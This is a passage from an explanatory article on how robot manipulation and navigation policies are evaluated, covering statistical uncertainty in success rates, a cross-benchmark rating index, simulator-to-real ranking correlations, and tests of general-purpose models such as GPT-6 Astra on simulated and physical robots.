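Even with identical interfaces, a small difference in success rates may be due to chance. In *VLM4VLA*, the policies built from Kosmos-2 and Qwen3VL-8B had the same training and the same test on SIMPLER. Kosmos-2's policy succeeded in 58 of 96 rollouts (60.4%) and Qwen3VL-8B's in 56 of 96 (58.3%).

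If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.604 × 0.396/96 + 0.583 × 0.417/96) ≈ 0.071,

or 7.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is the measured difference of 2.1 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −11.8 to 16.0. Kosmos-2 could be 16 points better than Qwen3VL-8B or 12 points worse. Two equally good policies would differ by at least two successes about four times in five, so the result does not establish which policy is better.

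Researchers can sometimes compare two policies more precisely by starting both from the same layouts and counting only the rollouts in which one succeeded and the other failed. That could not settle this comparison, because at best for Kosmos-2, the policies would differ in exactly two rollouts, with Kosmos-2 succeeding in both. If the policies were equally good, Kosmos-2 would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one that succeeded in both of those rollouts.

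With 96 rollouts per policy and success rates near 60%, the gap between two policies must be at least about 14 points for the interval to exclude zero. That threshold is too lenient for someone searching a whole table for large gaps. Nine policies form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, we would expect one or two pairs to pass the test by chance.

Researchers would need about 8,700 rollouts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one between Kosmos-2 and Qwen3VL-8B. That is feasible in a fast simulator, but not on a physical robot. Better policies are harder to compare in practice because the remaining differences are small. Distinguishing a success rate of 95% from one of 97% takes about 1,500 rollouts per policy, or 50 hours of robot time at two minutes a rollout. Paxton (2026), who writes a newsletter on robotics, quotes Jason Ma of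 the robotics company Dyna as calling evaluation "the bottleneck" for this reason.

Benchmarks that publish their success counts, as NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard does, at least let readers do this calculation. The leaderboard lists 112 successes in 420 rollouts for Cosmos3-Edge-Policy and 98 in 420 for π0-FAST, which it ranks one place lower. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 9.2 percentage points, so even 420 rollouts per model don't establish which one is better.

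### Joining benchmarks into one index

No benchmark has tested every policy. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* argues that there are many benchmarks but few leaderboards that continue to add new policies. The company Playground tries to solve this with its Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from different benchmarks into one rating per policy.

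The index uses a scale like the one for chess players. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. For two policies with ratings R_A and R_B, the odds that A outscores B are therefore

10^((R_A − R_B)/400).

Such a scale can link benchmarks through the policies they have in common. Suppose policy A has 5 to 1 odds of beating policy B on one benchmark, and B has 4 to 1 odds of beating policy C on another. The ratings then imply that A has 20 to 1 odds of beating C, even if A and C never took the same test. Because the scale compares policies within a benchmark, a success rate on one benchmark doesn't have to mean the same as a success rate on another.

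In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rating, 2051. π0, the best policy of October 2024, had about 1250, so the odds were about 100 to 1 that Astra would beat it. The leader's odds of beating π0 rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. Playground estimates that these odds now double every five weeks, compared with every five months before. General-purpose models took the top two places, ahead of every policy designed for robots.

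About three quarters of the ninefold rise came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released within eight days of each other. A doubling time based on so few steps could change a lot with the next release. But another Playground finding supports the acceleration without relying on the rating scale. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

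The ratings also rely on the assumption that one number can describe a policy's skill on every benchmark. *VLM4VLA* contradicts this, since the same nine models ranked in roughly opposite orders on CALVIN and SIMPLER. If A is strong at precise movements and C at household planning, the odds calculated through B may be badly wrong. The risk is greatest for policies with few results, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which Playground had rated on a single robot benchmark. The odds also don't measure how far a policy will outscore its rival, so a policy with 100 to 1 odds of outscoring π0 can still fail most tasks.

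This is the case on the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with physical robots. The best general-purpose model fully completes about one in ten of them, at a cost of about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. These figures include the failures, because

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate.

An attempt therefore costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. Playground projects that, if the recent pace of improvement lasts another year, the leading model will complete nine in ten of these tasks for about $12 each. Nearly all of the saving would come from fewer failures, with the price of an attempt unchanged.

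A rating also depends on both the model and its interface. The general-purpose models in the index control robots by writing code, and across 21 of them, coding ability had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the rating. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher. Playground believes their developers trained them specifically for robot use, though it says public results cannot confirm this. If it is right, part of their lead over other general-purpose models comes from robot-specific training, which specialised policies have always had.

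Playground invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it has a commercial interest in the index. That is a reason to check a surprising result against the benchmark it came from, though it is not evidence that the ratings are biased.

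## Whether a simulator ranks policies as the real world does

A developer choosing a policy for a physical robot may have only simulator results to go by. The simulator may rank the policies in the wrong order, or it may rank them correctly but give the wrong success rates. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilds a robot's workspace in simulation. In both test tasks, three policies ranked in the same order in the simulator as on the robot, so a developer could have used the simulator to pick the best one. But nearly all the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low.

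### Three measures of agreement

To measure rank agreement, researchers run the same policies in the simulator and on a physical robot, then compare the two lists of scores. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²),

where Rᵢ is policy i's score on the robot, Sᵢ is its score in the simulator, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages. It equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, so a simulator that halves every score still gets a perfect r.

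The Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of policies and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks. It ignores the size of the gaps between policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies costs as much as swapping two very different ones.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure that comes from SIMPLER, takes those gaps into account:

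MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × vᵢⱼ),

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. For each policy, the formula takes the largest physical gap to any policy on the wrong side of it, and then averages these gaps. A value of 0 means that the order is right throughout.

Suppose policies A, B and C score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40 on the robot, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.35 in the simulator. A ranks first in both, so its largest violation is 0. The simulator reverses B and C, which are 0.10 apart on the robot, so each has a largest violation of 0.10. The MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.067, while r is 0.92 and ρ is 0.5. The MMRV is low because a developer who chose C over B would get a success rate only ten percentage points lower on the robot. One swap lowers ρ this much because there are only three policies to rank.

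### From Habitat to SIMPLER

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied whether navigation models rank the same in simulation as in the real world. They scanned a laboratory in 3D, loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine models both in the scan and on a small wheeled robot in the real room. The robot was given the distance and direction to a point and had to stop within 0.2 metres of it.

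With the settings from Habitat's 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and physical success rates was only 0.18. For SPL, the path-efficiency score, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the robot. Much of the problem came from collisions. A virtual robot that hit a wall slid along it, and models trained in Habitat had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles, but the physical robot stopped when it touched a wall.

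Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation. This raised it to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL and left five reversed pairs. Because they chose the settings this way, the correlation may be lower for other models and rooms. Their main recommendation was to judge a simulator by how well it predicts physical results instead of by how realistic it looks.

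SIMPLER brought this kind of validation to robot arms in 2024. Its developers manually rebuilt scenes from existing robot datasets and placed the background of a real photograph behind the simulated objects, so that the images would resemble the real ones the policies were trained on. They found that scores in simulation correlated strongly with physical results. But a pasted photograph is correct from only one viewpoint, and most recent policies also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that SIMPLER's scores correlate poorly with physical performance for recent general-purpose robot policies.

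SIMPLER is also limited by its small number of scenes. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically built 70 simulated scenes from the same collection of robot videos used for four of SIMPLER's scenes. Every policy they compared scored much higher on the four than on the 70. But they checked rank agreement with the real world on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded both in simulation and on the robot, and one failed in both.

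Many simulator developers now compare their results with RoboArena, a shared physical benchmark. As Jangir and colleagues describe it, people at different sites set up a scene, run the policies on a robot and judge the results. All the sites use the DROID set-up, a seven-jointed arm with external cameras and one on the wrist. RoboArena reports how much of each task the policies completed and ranks the policies from head-to-head comparisons. Because the trials cover many rooms and tasks, they are a better reference than a few tests in one laboratory.

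### PolaRiS: scenes rebuilt from video

PolaRiS, released in December 2025, avoids the wrist-camera problem by rebuilding the whole scene in three dimensions. A user films the room for two to five minutes. Software represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured discs and adjusts them until their rendered images match the video, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It also extracts solid surfaces, which a physics engine needs to calculate contacts. A generative model turns photographs of the objects into 3D models, and the user places these in the scene and defines what counts as success. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

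Jain and colleagues tested PolaRiS with six pairs of real and simulated scenes at two institutions. The tasks included putting a cup on a cutting board and stacking blocks on a tray. They compared four VLAs: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and PaliGemma-binning. They ran each policy 20 times per scene on the physical robot and 50 times in the simulator, and gave partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting the object.

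Before the simulated tests, Jain and colleagues gave every policy 1,000 steps of extra training on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, which shared no objects with the test scenes. Without this training, the policies completed some tasks, but the correlation was too low to rank them accurately.

The training was needed mainly because of how the simulated scenes looked. In one experiment, π0-FAST received real camera images while the arm followed movements calculated by the simulator, and its performance did not drop. With simulated images and real movements, its performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. A few hundred training steps improved the correlation substantially, but too many made it worse.

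With the extra training, the correlation between simulated and physical scores averaged 0.9 across the six scenes, with a low of 0.81. PolaRiS scores also correlated at 0.98 with RoboArena's progress scores. Jain and colleagues caution that their scenes contain only rigid objects, whereas RoboArena also includes soft objects and complicated contacts that simulators still handle badly.

LIBERO, a conventional benchmark, revealed little about how well the same policies performed on physical robots. Jain and colleagues trained each policy on LIBERO for 50,000 steps and ran it 4,500 times. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, yet on physical robots they ranged from poor to very good. More rollouts would not have helped, since the standard error was already only about 0.4 points. LIBERO tested the policies on tasks they had trained on, and LIBERO-PRO showed that a policy can succeed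 on such tasks by repeating familiar movements. Open-loop error, the average error of a policy's predicted movements on recorded data, also had little correlation with physical performance.

### Three simulators compared on the same tasks

PolaRiS was tested by its own developers. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, published in June 2026, introduces no new simulator and compares three existing ones, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. REALM, released in late 2025, combines realistic images with robot control matched to the physical arm.

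The researchers set up matching versions of nine tabletop tasks in simulation and on a physical DROID robot, although SIMPLER could run only seven of them. They tested π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of GR00T under four kinds of change: appearance (such as lighting or blur), the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, and unfamiliar objects. They ran each policy 20 times in simulation and 5 times on the robot for every combination of task and change. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the simulated and physical rankings of the five policies. SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects.

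| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Object positions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.50 | – | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

REALM's rankings agree best with real-world rankings on average, but no simulator is best in every condition. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the physical tests when the wording changed, but its order was unrelated to the physical one when the appearance changed.

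These differences are weaker evidence than they appear. Swapping two neighbouring policies in a ranking of five lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9, so REALM's lead over VLA-Arena amounts to little more than one such swap per ranking. A random order of five policies would reach 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. REALM's four results are also not independent, because it gave the same order for three of the four changes and nearly the same order for the other.

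The real-world ranking of the policies is also uncertain. Each policy had 45 real rollouts for each kind of change, five on each of nine tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. This noise tends to lower the correlation between simulated and real results, so it would often be below 1 even for a perfect simulator.

PolaRiS's average of 0.9 is a Pearson correlation, so it is not comparable to REALM's 0.70. The average Pearson correlation was 0.785 for REALM, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SIMPLER. When the researchers trained the policies on a few demonstrations per task in REALM, its Pearson correlation rose to 0.878, close to that of PolaRiS, and its Spearman correlation rose to 0.875. The policies in PolaRiS had also received simulator training, which may explain its good result as much as its scanned scenes do, although the two studies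 used different tasks and policies.

### Whether policies fail for the same reasons

A developer may also want to know what a policy struggles with, for example whether it is more likely to fail when the mug is in a new place or when it is an unfamiliar mug. The June comparison measured this with a sensitivity score for each policy and kind of change:

I = (S_max − S) / (S_max − S_min),

where S is the policy's success rate under that change, and S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest success rates under any of the changes. The most harmful change for a policy scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. The table shows the averages over the five policies.

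| Test | Appearance | Wording | Object positions | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | – |

Only REALM ranked the four changes in the same order as tests on the physical robot. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would conclude that changes in object position were the main problem and might collect training data with more varied positions, but on the physical robot the policies had more trouble with unfamiliar objects.

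The result comes from a modified version of REALM, not the one released. The original test of object positions moved only the surrounding objects, and the researchers changed it to move the object the robot had to handle as well. They also added some missing tests to the other simulators. To check whether differences between the simulated objects might explain the results, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed, but the order of the policies did not.

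Training in the simulator can distort the sensitivity scores. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best match with the physical robot. With 20, the match was worse than with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and no longer reacted to changes such as new wording.

### One skill in many rooms

In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes instead of copying particular rooms as PolaRiS did. They used the scenes to test policies on eight kinds of task without first training them on the benchmark. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated and physical results.

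Both figures are for one task, picking up an object, where Kim and colleagues compared simulator results with 752 trials from RoboArena. They also found positive correlations for opening and closing things, but these are much less certain because there were fewer physical trials. The study is good evidence that a simulator can rank policies on a simple skill without copying the real room, but it doesn't show this for tasks like putting one object next to another.

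Kim and colleagues also found that the gap between two policies' success rates can depend on how the instruction is worded. When the instruction used verbs that were common in the DROID training data, π0's success rate was within one percentage point of π0.5's. With other wording, the gap was 14 points. A simulator and a physical test could therefore give different comparisons of the same two policies just because their instructions are worded differently.

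### Simulators learned from video

Other researchers have replaced the physics engine with a video model. A learned simulator, also called a world model, receives the current camera images and the policy's next movement, and generates the images that should follow. The policy chooses its next movement from those images, so the test is closed-loop, and nobody has to build a 3D scene. But these simulators usually keep no record of where the objects are. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that only 6 of 163 papers that built a world model provided a way to look up the state of objects during a run. A VLM or a person therefore has to watch the video and judge whether the policy succeeded.

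In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest correlations for a learned simulator. They trained a video model on DROID recordings, started it from the opening images of RoboArena trials, and let eight policies act in it for 30 seconds at a time. GPT-4o scored the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5. Across the eight policies, these scores correlated with RoboArena's ranking scores at 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman).

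The scoring method affected this result. In a generated video, an object may vanish as the gripper reaches it, and a pass-or-fail score would count that as the policy's failure. GPT-4o therefore gave partial credit for progress up to such an error. It judged success from the two fixed cameras and used the wrist camera, where such errors were most common, only to detect them. The Spearman correlation fell to 0.922 with pass-or-fail scores, and to 0.862 when GPT-4o also judged success from the wrist camera. Using Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge lowered the Pearson correlation to 0.944, so the result does not depend on one judge.

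Ctrl-World, an earlier learned simulator, did much worse when PolaRiS's developers tested it. It often generated impossible events when the robot touched an object, so even people found the videos hard to score, and it clearly misranked some policies. Its MMRV was 0.22, which means that the policies' worst misrankings averaged 22 points on the physical robot, compared with about 7 in the example with policies A, B and C.

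Ctrl-World did far better in another test, for which *BWM* (2026) lists a Pearson correlation of 0.986 across five versions of π0.5. But that test compared Ctrl-World with RoboTwin, another simulator, so the result does not show agreement with physical robots. The five versions also differed in strength by design, which makes them easier to rank.

RoboWorld's better result may come from its improved video model, the partial credit, the larger number of rollouts or the choice of policies. Finding out which would require running both learned simulators with the same policies and the same judge. Jeon and colleagues compared the two models' videos, but only when both followed recorded movements, which does not test how well they rank policies.

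*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six RoboArena policies, but its learned simulator predicted each trial's outcome from the movements the policy had already made on the physical robot. This is easier than a closed-loop test, where errors in the generated images could lead the policy to choose different movements.

### How a high correlation can mislead

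A single weak policy can produce a high Pearson correlation. Suppose four policies score 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.05 on the robot, and 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05 in the simulator. The simulator reverses the order of the top three, so the Spearman correlation is 0.2, but the Pearson correlation is still 0.95 because the fourth policy scores far below the others in both tests.

*AnyRank* (2026) reports a similar result for real policies. Across seven RoboArena policies, Ctrl-World's scores correlated highly with physical results, but the correlation depended on one policy, PG-Bin, and the scores were a poor guide to the order of the other six. A separate set of 20 physical trials per policy did not rank those six well either, so their performance may have been too close for any small test to separate. PG-Bin appears to be PaliGemma-binning, one of the four policies in PolaRiS, so PolaRiS's average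 correlation of 0.9 may also depend on it.

Combining several tasks in one correlation can have the same effect. For example, policy A might succeed more often than policy B on a physical robot, by 0.9 to 0.8 on an easy task and by 0.2 to 0.1 on a hard one. A simulator that swapped the two policies' scores on each task would rank them wrongly both times, but its correlation with the real results over the four points would be 0.96 because it correctly shows that one task is harder. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlation over 16 combinations of method and task, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over four policies at several levels of difficulty. Correlations like these can be high because the simulator reflects the difficulty of the tasks, the quality of the policies, or both.

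*MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for safe manipulation, also pools policies and settings in its correlation, which is 0.91 for task success over 12 points. But it reports how the policies rank within each setting too, which is more useful to someone choosing a policy. Its three policies ranked the same in the simulator and on the robot in all four settings. Three policies are still very few, since a random order would be right one time in six in any one setting.

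Most of this research is limited by the small number of policies tested. A correlation of 0.9 across four policies would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1. PolaRiS has stronger evidence because its correlation was high in all six scenes, but testing in more scenes would not establish how it would rank other policies. RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 across eight policies has an interval from about 0.94 to almost 1, provided that no single policy accounts for the high correlation.

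The studies also share much of their evidence. PolaRiS, MolmoSpaces and RoboWorld all use RoboArena's physical results, and many of the policies tested are closely related. For example, *OSCAR* (2026) uses its own learned simulator to test two versions of π0 and five variants of a PaliGemma policy. Several high correlations with the same physical results, for a small group of related policies, are therefore not independent confirmations.

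A result from RoboWorld raises a similar doubt. Jeon and colleagues edited the opening images so that the robot seemed to be in places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or an operating room. The correlation with RoboArena's original ranking was still 0.970. They suggest that developers could therefore test policies for places that are hard to reach. But the result also means that the correlation can be high even when the simulated places don't resemble those in the physical trials. The policies may differ so much in general strength that almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly. In that case, the high correlation would be weak evidence that RoboWorld could detect which policy is better in a particular kitchen.

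Tests by a simulator's own developers have also produced better results than the June 2026 comparison.

| Simulator | Who ran the test | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | Its developers | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| MolmoSpaces, picking only | Its developers | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| PolaRiS | Its developers | 0.90 | – |
| REALM | June 2026 comparison | 0.785 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | June 2026 comparison | 0.725 | 0.575 |
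| SIMPLER | June 2026 comparison | 0.402 | 0.40 |

Bias could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the studies. RoboWorld and MolmoSpaces were compared with RoboArena's large pool of physical trials, which reduces noise, while the June comparison deliberately changed the tasks in ways that make policies harder to rank. Developers can still choose the scenes, the scoring rules and the amount of extra training after seeing how well the simulated and real results agree. The best check would be for outside researchers to fix all these choices in advance and then test policies that the developers had never used.

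PolaRiS and the adjusted version of REALM give copies of the policies extra simulator training and then rank those copies, assuming that the training affects every policy about equally. A developer usually cannot train a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra in this way, so the correlations found after such training may not hold for it.

Agreement also depends on the kind of task. In *X2Real* (2026), which reproduces a physical test booth in simulation, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 on general manipulation tasks, but for the total score it was 0.84. Policies could make up for small differences between the simulator and the real booth by retrying, but on precision tasks one failed attempt often ruined the rest.

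On this evidence, a good simulator can identify policies that are clearly weaker than the rest, at least for handling rigid objects, but it cannot yet replace physical trials for choosing between policies that perform similarly. *AnyRank* uses simulated results as a first estimate of the ranking, then updates it with physical comparisons. The paper still describes existing simulators as weak predictors of physical performance when starting conditions vary widely, as they do between home kitchens.

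## Whether high simulator scores carry over to physical robots

A developer can use a correct ranking to choose a policy, but not to predict how often that policy will succeed. If a policy puts the clean mug in the cupboard in 95% of simulated rollouts and 60% of physical ones, its sim-to-real gap is 35 percentage points. To measure the gap, researchers have to run the same policy on matching tasks in simulation and on a physical robot, with the same information and time. Most published comparisons change at least one of these conditions, so the differences they report can be larger or smaller than the actual gap.

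### Looking for a couch in six real homes

Early evidence that high simulator scores may not carry over to physical robots came from navigation. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested a small wheeled robot in six homes it had never been in. The robot had to look for a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed, and it succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the right kind of object.

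They compared three policies over 60 episodes each. The classical policy builds a map from depth readings, marks the objects it recognises, and explores the nearest unknown area until the target appears. The modular policy builds the same map but lets a trained network choose where to explore. The end-to-end policy is a single network that converts camera images and depth readings into movements without building a map. The table shows success rates in percent.

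| Policy | Simulated benchmark | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78 | 80 |
| Modular | 81 | 90 |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77 | – |
| End-to-end, version used in all six homes | 48 | 23 |

Gervet and colleagues summarise the end-to-end result as a fall from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, but the two figures come from different versions of the policy. The version tested in all six homes had scored 48% in simulation, so it fell by about 25 percentage points.

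The version that scored 77% in simulation did even worse on the robot. Before the main test, the researchers tried four versions for ten episodes each in one home. The first was the 77% version. For the second, they matched the simulated camera to the robot's. For the third, they also replaced an object recogniser trained on simulated images with one trained on real photographs, and for the fourth they left out a final stage of reinforcement learning. The four versions scored 77%, 71%, 61% and 48% in simulation, but succeeded in 0, 0, 1 and 3 of their ten episodes on the robot.

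Ten episodes each are too few to rank the four versions. The last version succeeded three times and the first never did, but if those three successes had been divided at random between the two, the last would have received all of them about one time in ten. However, a policy with a true success rate of 77% would almost never fail all ten episodes. The choices that raised the simulated score brought no gain on the robot.

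The main cause was the difference between simulated and real images. An object recogniser trained on simulated images scored 0.45 out of 1 on such images and 0.10 on real ones. The end-to-end policy chose every movement from images, so this difference affected every step. The other two policies converted the images to a floor plan of five-centimetre squares with labels such as "couch", and such a plan looks much the same in a simulator and in a home. They could also use a recogniser trained on photographs without retraining their other parts.

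The network that chose where the modular policy explored had learned entirely in simulated homes and still worked in real ones, so training in simulation was not the problem in itself. The network may even have helped, since the modular policy found its target in 54 of 60 episodes and the classical policy in 48, though a difference of six could be chance.

The modular policy did well, but its failures in simulation had different causes from its failures in real homes. In simulation, it failed in 18.6% of episodes. Unrecognised objects accounted for 10.1 percentage points of that, often because the 3D scan had distorted them, and faults in the scanned floor and walls accounted for another 5.5. None of its six failures in real homes had either cause. Five came from the depth sensor, which can misread mirrors and television screens. The simulated benchmark supplied perfect depth readings. A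 developer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked on object recognition, which would have prevented none of the failures in real homes.

### GPT-6 Astra in twelve simulated tests

General-purpose models avoid part of this problem because their training images are not all simulated. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, published by SenseTime and partners in October 2026, reports the broadest test of such a model. The researchers ran Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO-PRO, which it nearly solved, and on eight physical robots.

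Astra had two kinds of help in most of the simulated tests. It first studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs, which the researchers froze before testing. As on LIBERO-PRO, failed rollouts could also continue for up to ten times the standard number of steps. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | What the policy controls | Best published result | Astra, standard limit | Astra, up to ten times the limit |
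|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Arm, several tasks in a row | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Arm, altered tasks | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Arm, 9 to 16 skills in a row | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| RoboDojo | Two arms | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| RoboLab | Arm, no training data | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| SIMPLE | Humanoid | 92.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| BEHAVIOR | Wheeled robot, household chores | 14.8 | 37.0 | – |
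| DexJoCo | Arms with fingered hands | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| Bench2Dex | Two fingered hands | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| RxR-CE | Navigation by written directions | 76.5 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| R2R-CE | Navigation by written directions | 81.3 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| LHPR-VLN | Navigation to two to four goals in order | 5.3 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

Only the standard-limit column is comparable with the published results, but the conditions still differ. On LHPR-VLN, for example, the researchers kept only the 114 of 205 test episodes in which every target was visible along the reference route.

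Extra steps helped most on tasks that need repeated correction. With them, Astra's success rate tripled on RoboDojo and more than doubled on Bench2Dex. They helped much less on LHPR-VLN, because a wrong stop there moves the robot on to the next goal and cannot be undone. Astra reached more than 60% of the individual goals on that benchmark but completed fewer than 30% of the full sequences.

Demonstrations also raised Astra's success rate on four SIMPLE tasks, from 70.8% of rollouts to 90.8% at the standard limit. The package was less useful on tasks that differed from the demonstrated ones. Astra did worst in RoboDojo's "open" group, which has no demonstrations of its own, so Astra had to rely on notes about other tasks.

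The simulator stopped while Astra was computing, which was the most artificial condition of the test. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation to use that time. With the extended limit, a rollout took more than three hours on average.

### The same model on eight physical robots

The researchers removed both kinds of help on the physical robots. Astra received no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits, camera positions and, on some robots, advice about where to grasp. Most trials had a time limit of about an hour instead of a step limit. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the outcome.

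The robots ranged from single arms to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, and Astra controlled all of them without robot-specific training. The table shows some of the tasks.

| Task | Robot | Successes | Minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks in a box | Single arm | 6 of 6 | 7–11 |
| Nest containers in a bowl | Single arm | 3 of 3 | 15–24 |
| Fold clothes or cloth | Three single arms | 6 of 9 | 9–196 |
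| Insert a plug into a socket | Three single arms | 0 of 11 | 7–37 |
| Follow directions or search a room | Wheeled base with arm | 9 of 23 | Up to 8 |
| Put flowers in a basket | Wheeled robot with two arms | 0 of 2 | 60 |
| Walk to a table and stop | Humanoid | 3 of 3 | 8–13 |
| Pick up a soft toy and drop it | Humanoid | 2 of 3 | 75–88 (successes) |

Across the robots, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials that the researchers class as rigid pick-and-place. The folding results are harder to interpret because the operators had no common standard for a well-folded cloth. A two-armed robot also completed all 14 reported attempts at 12 other tasks, such as putting pens in a holder, which took 11 to 14 minutes. The researchers present these attempts as demonstrations of what Astra can do, so they should not be read as a success rate.

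Astra's 100% on LIBERO-Long++ can't be compared directly with its 0 of 11 on plugs with physical arms, because LIBERO-Long++ has no plugs. RoboDojo offers a better comparison because its eight precision tasks include plugging in a charger and inserting a key. Astra attempted each task three times without demonstrations and completed none of the 24 rollouts. With demonstrations, it completed 15%. Astra was therefore already weak at insertion in simulation when it had no more help than on the physical arms.

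Pick-and-place went well in both settings. The study is good evidence that success carries over for simple handling of solid objects, but we can't tell from it how many points each kind of task loses on hardware. The samples are also small. Even if we ignore differences between robots, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 73% to almost 100% for pick-and-place and from 0 to about 28% for plugs.

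### Simulated humanoids and simulated jobs

Some high scores fall even in simulation once the task includes a whole body. Artificial Analysis tested this in November 2026 with a simulated Unitree G1. After practice, each model attempted ten household and light industrial tasks, each in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Results differed sharply between skills, which the averages don't show. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing the package it was carrying or passing, and most played a full melody on a toy piano in most episodes. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

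The walking result agrees with the three successful trials on the physical G1, though the manufacturer's controller moved the legs in those trials. There is no such match for the other skills. Artificial Analysis had previewed a test with physical robot arms a month earlier, but an arm fixed in a laboratory does different tasks from a humanoid that has to walk, look around and use two hands. The difference between the two scores would therefore not measure a sim-to-real gap.

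Robots' Last Exam comes closer to isolating the effect of the body. Models must complete whole jobs, such as making a latte or scanning a customer's shopping, in simulated workplaces that the developers rebuilt from photographs and videos of people at work. The models are told what to deliver but get no step-by-step instructions. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, nine models attempted 16 such jobs under two conditions.

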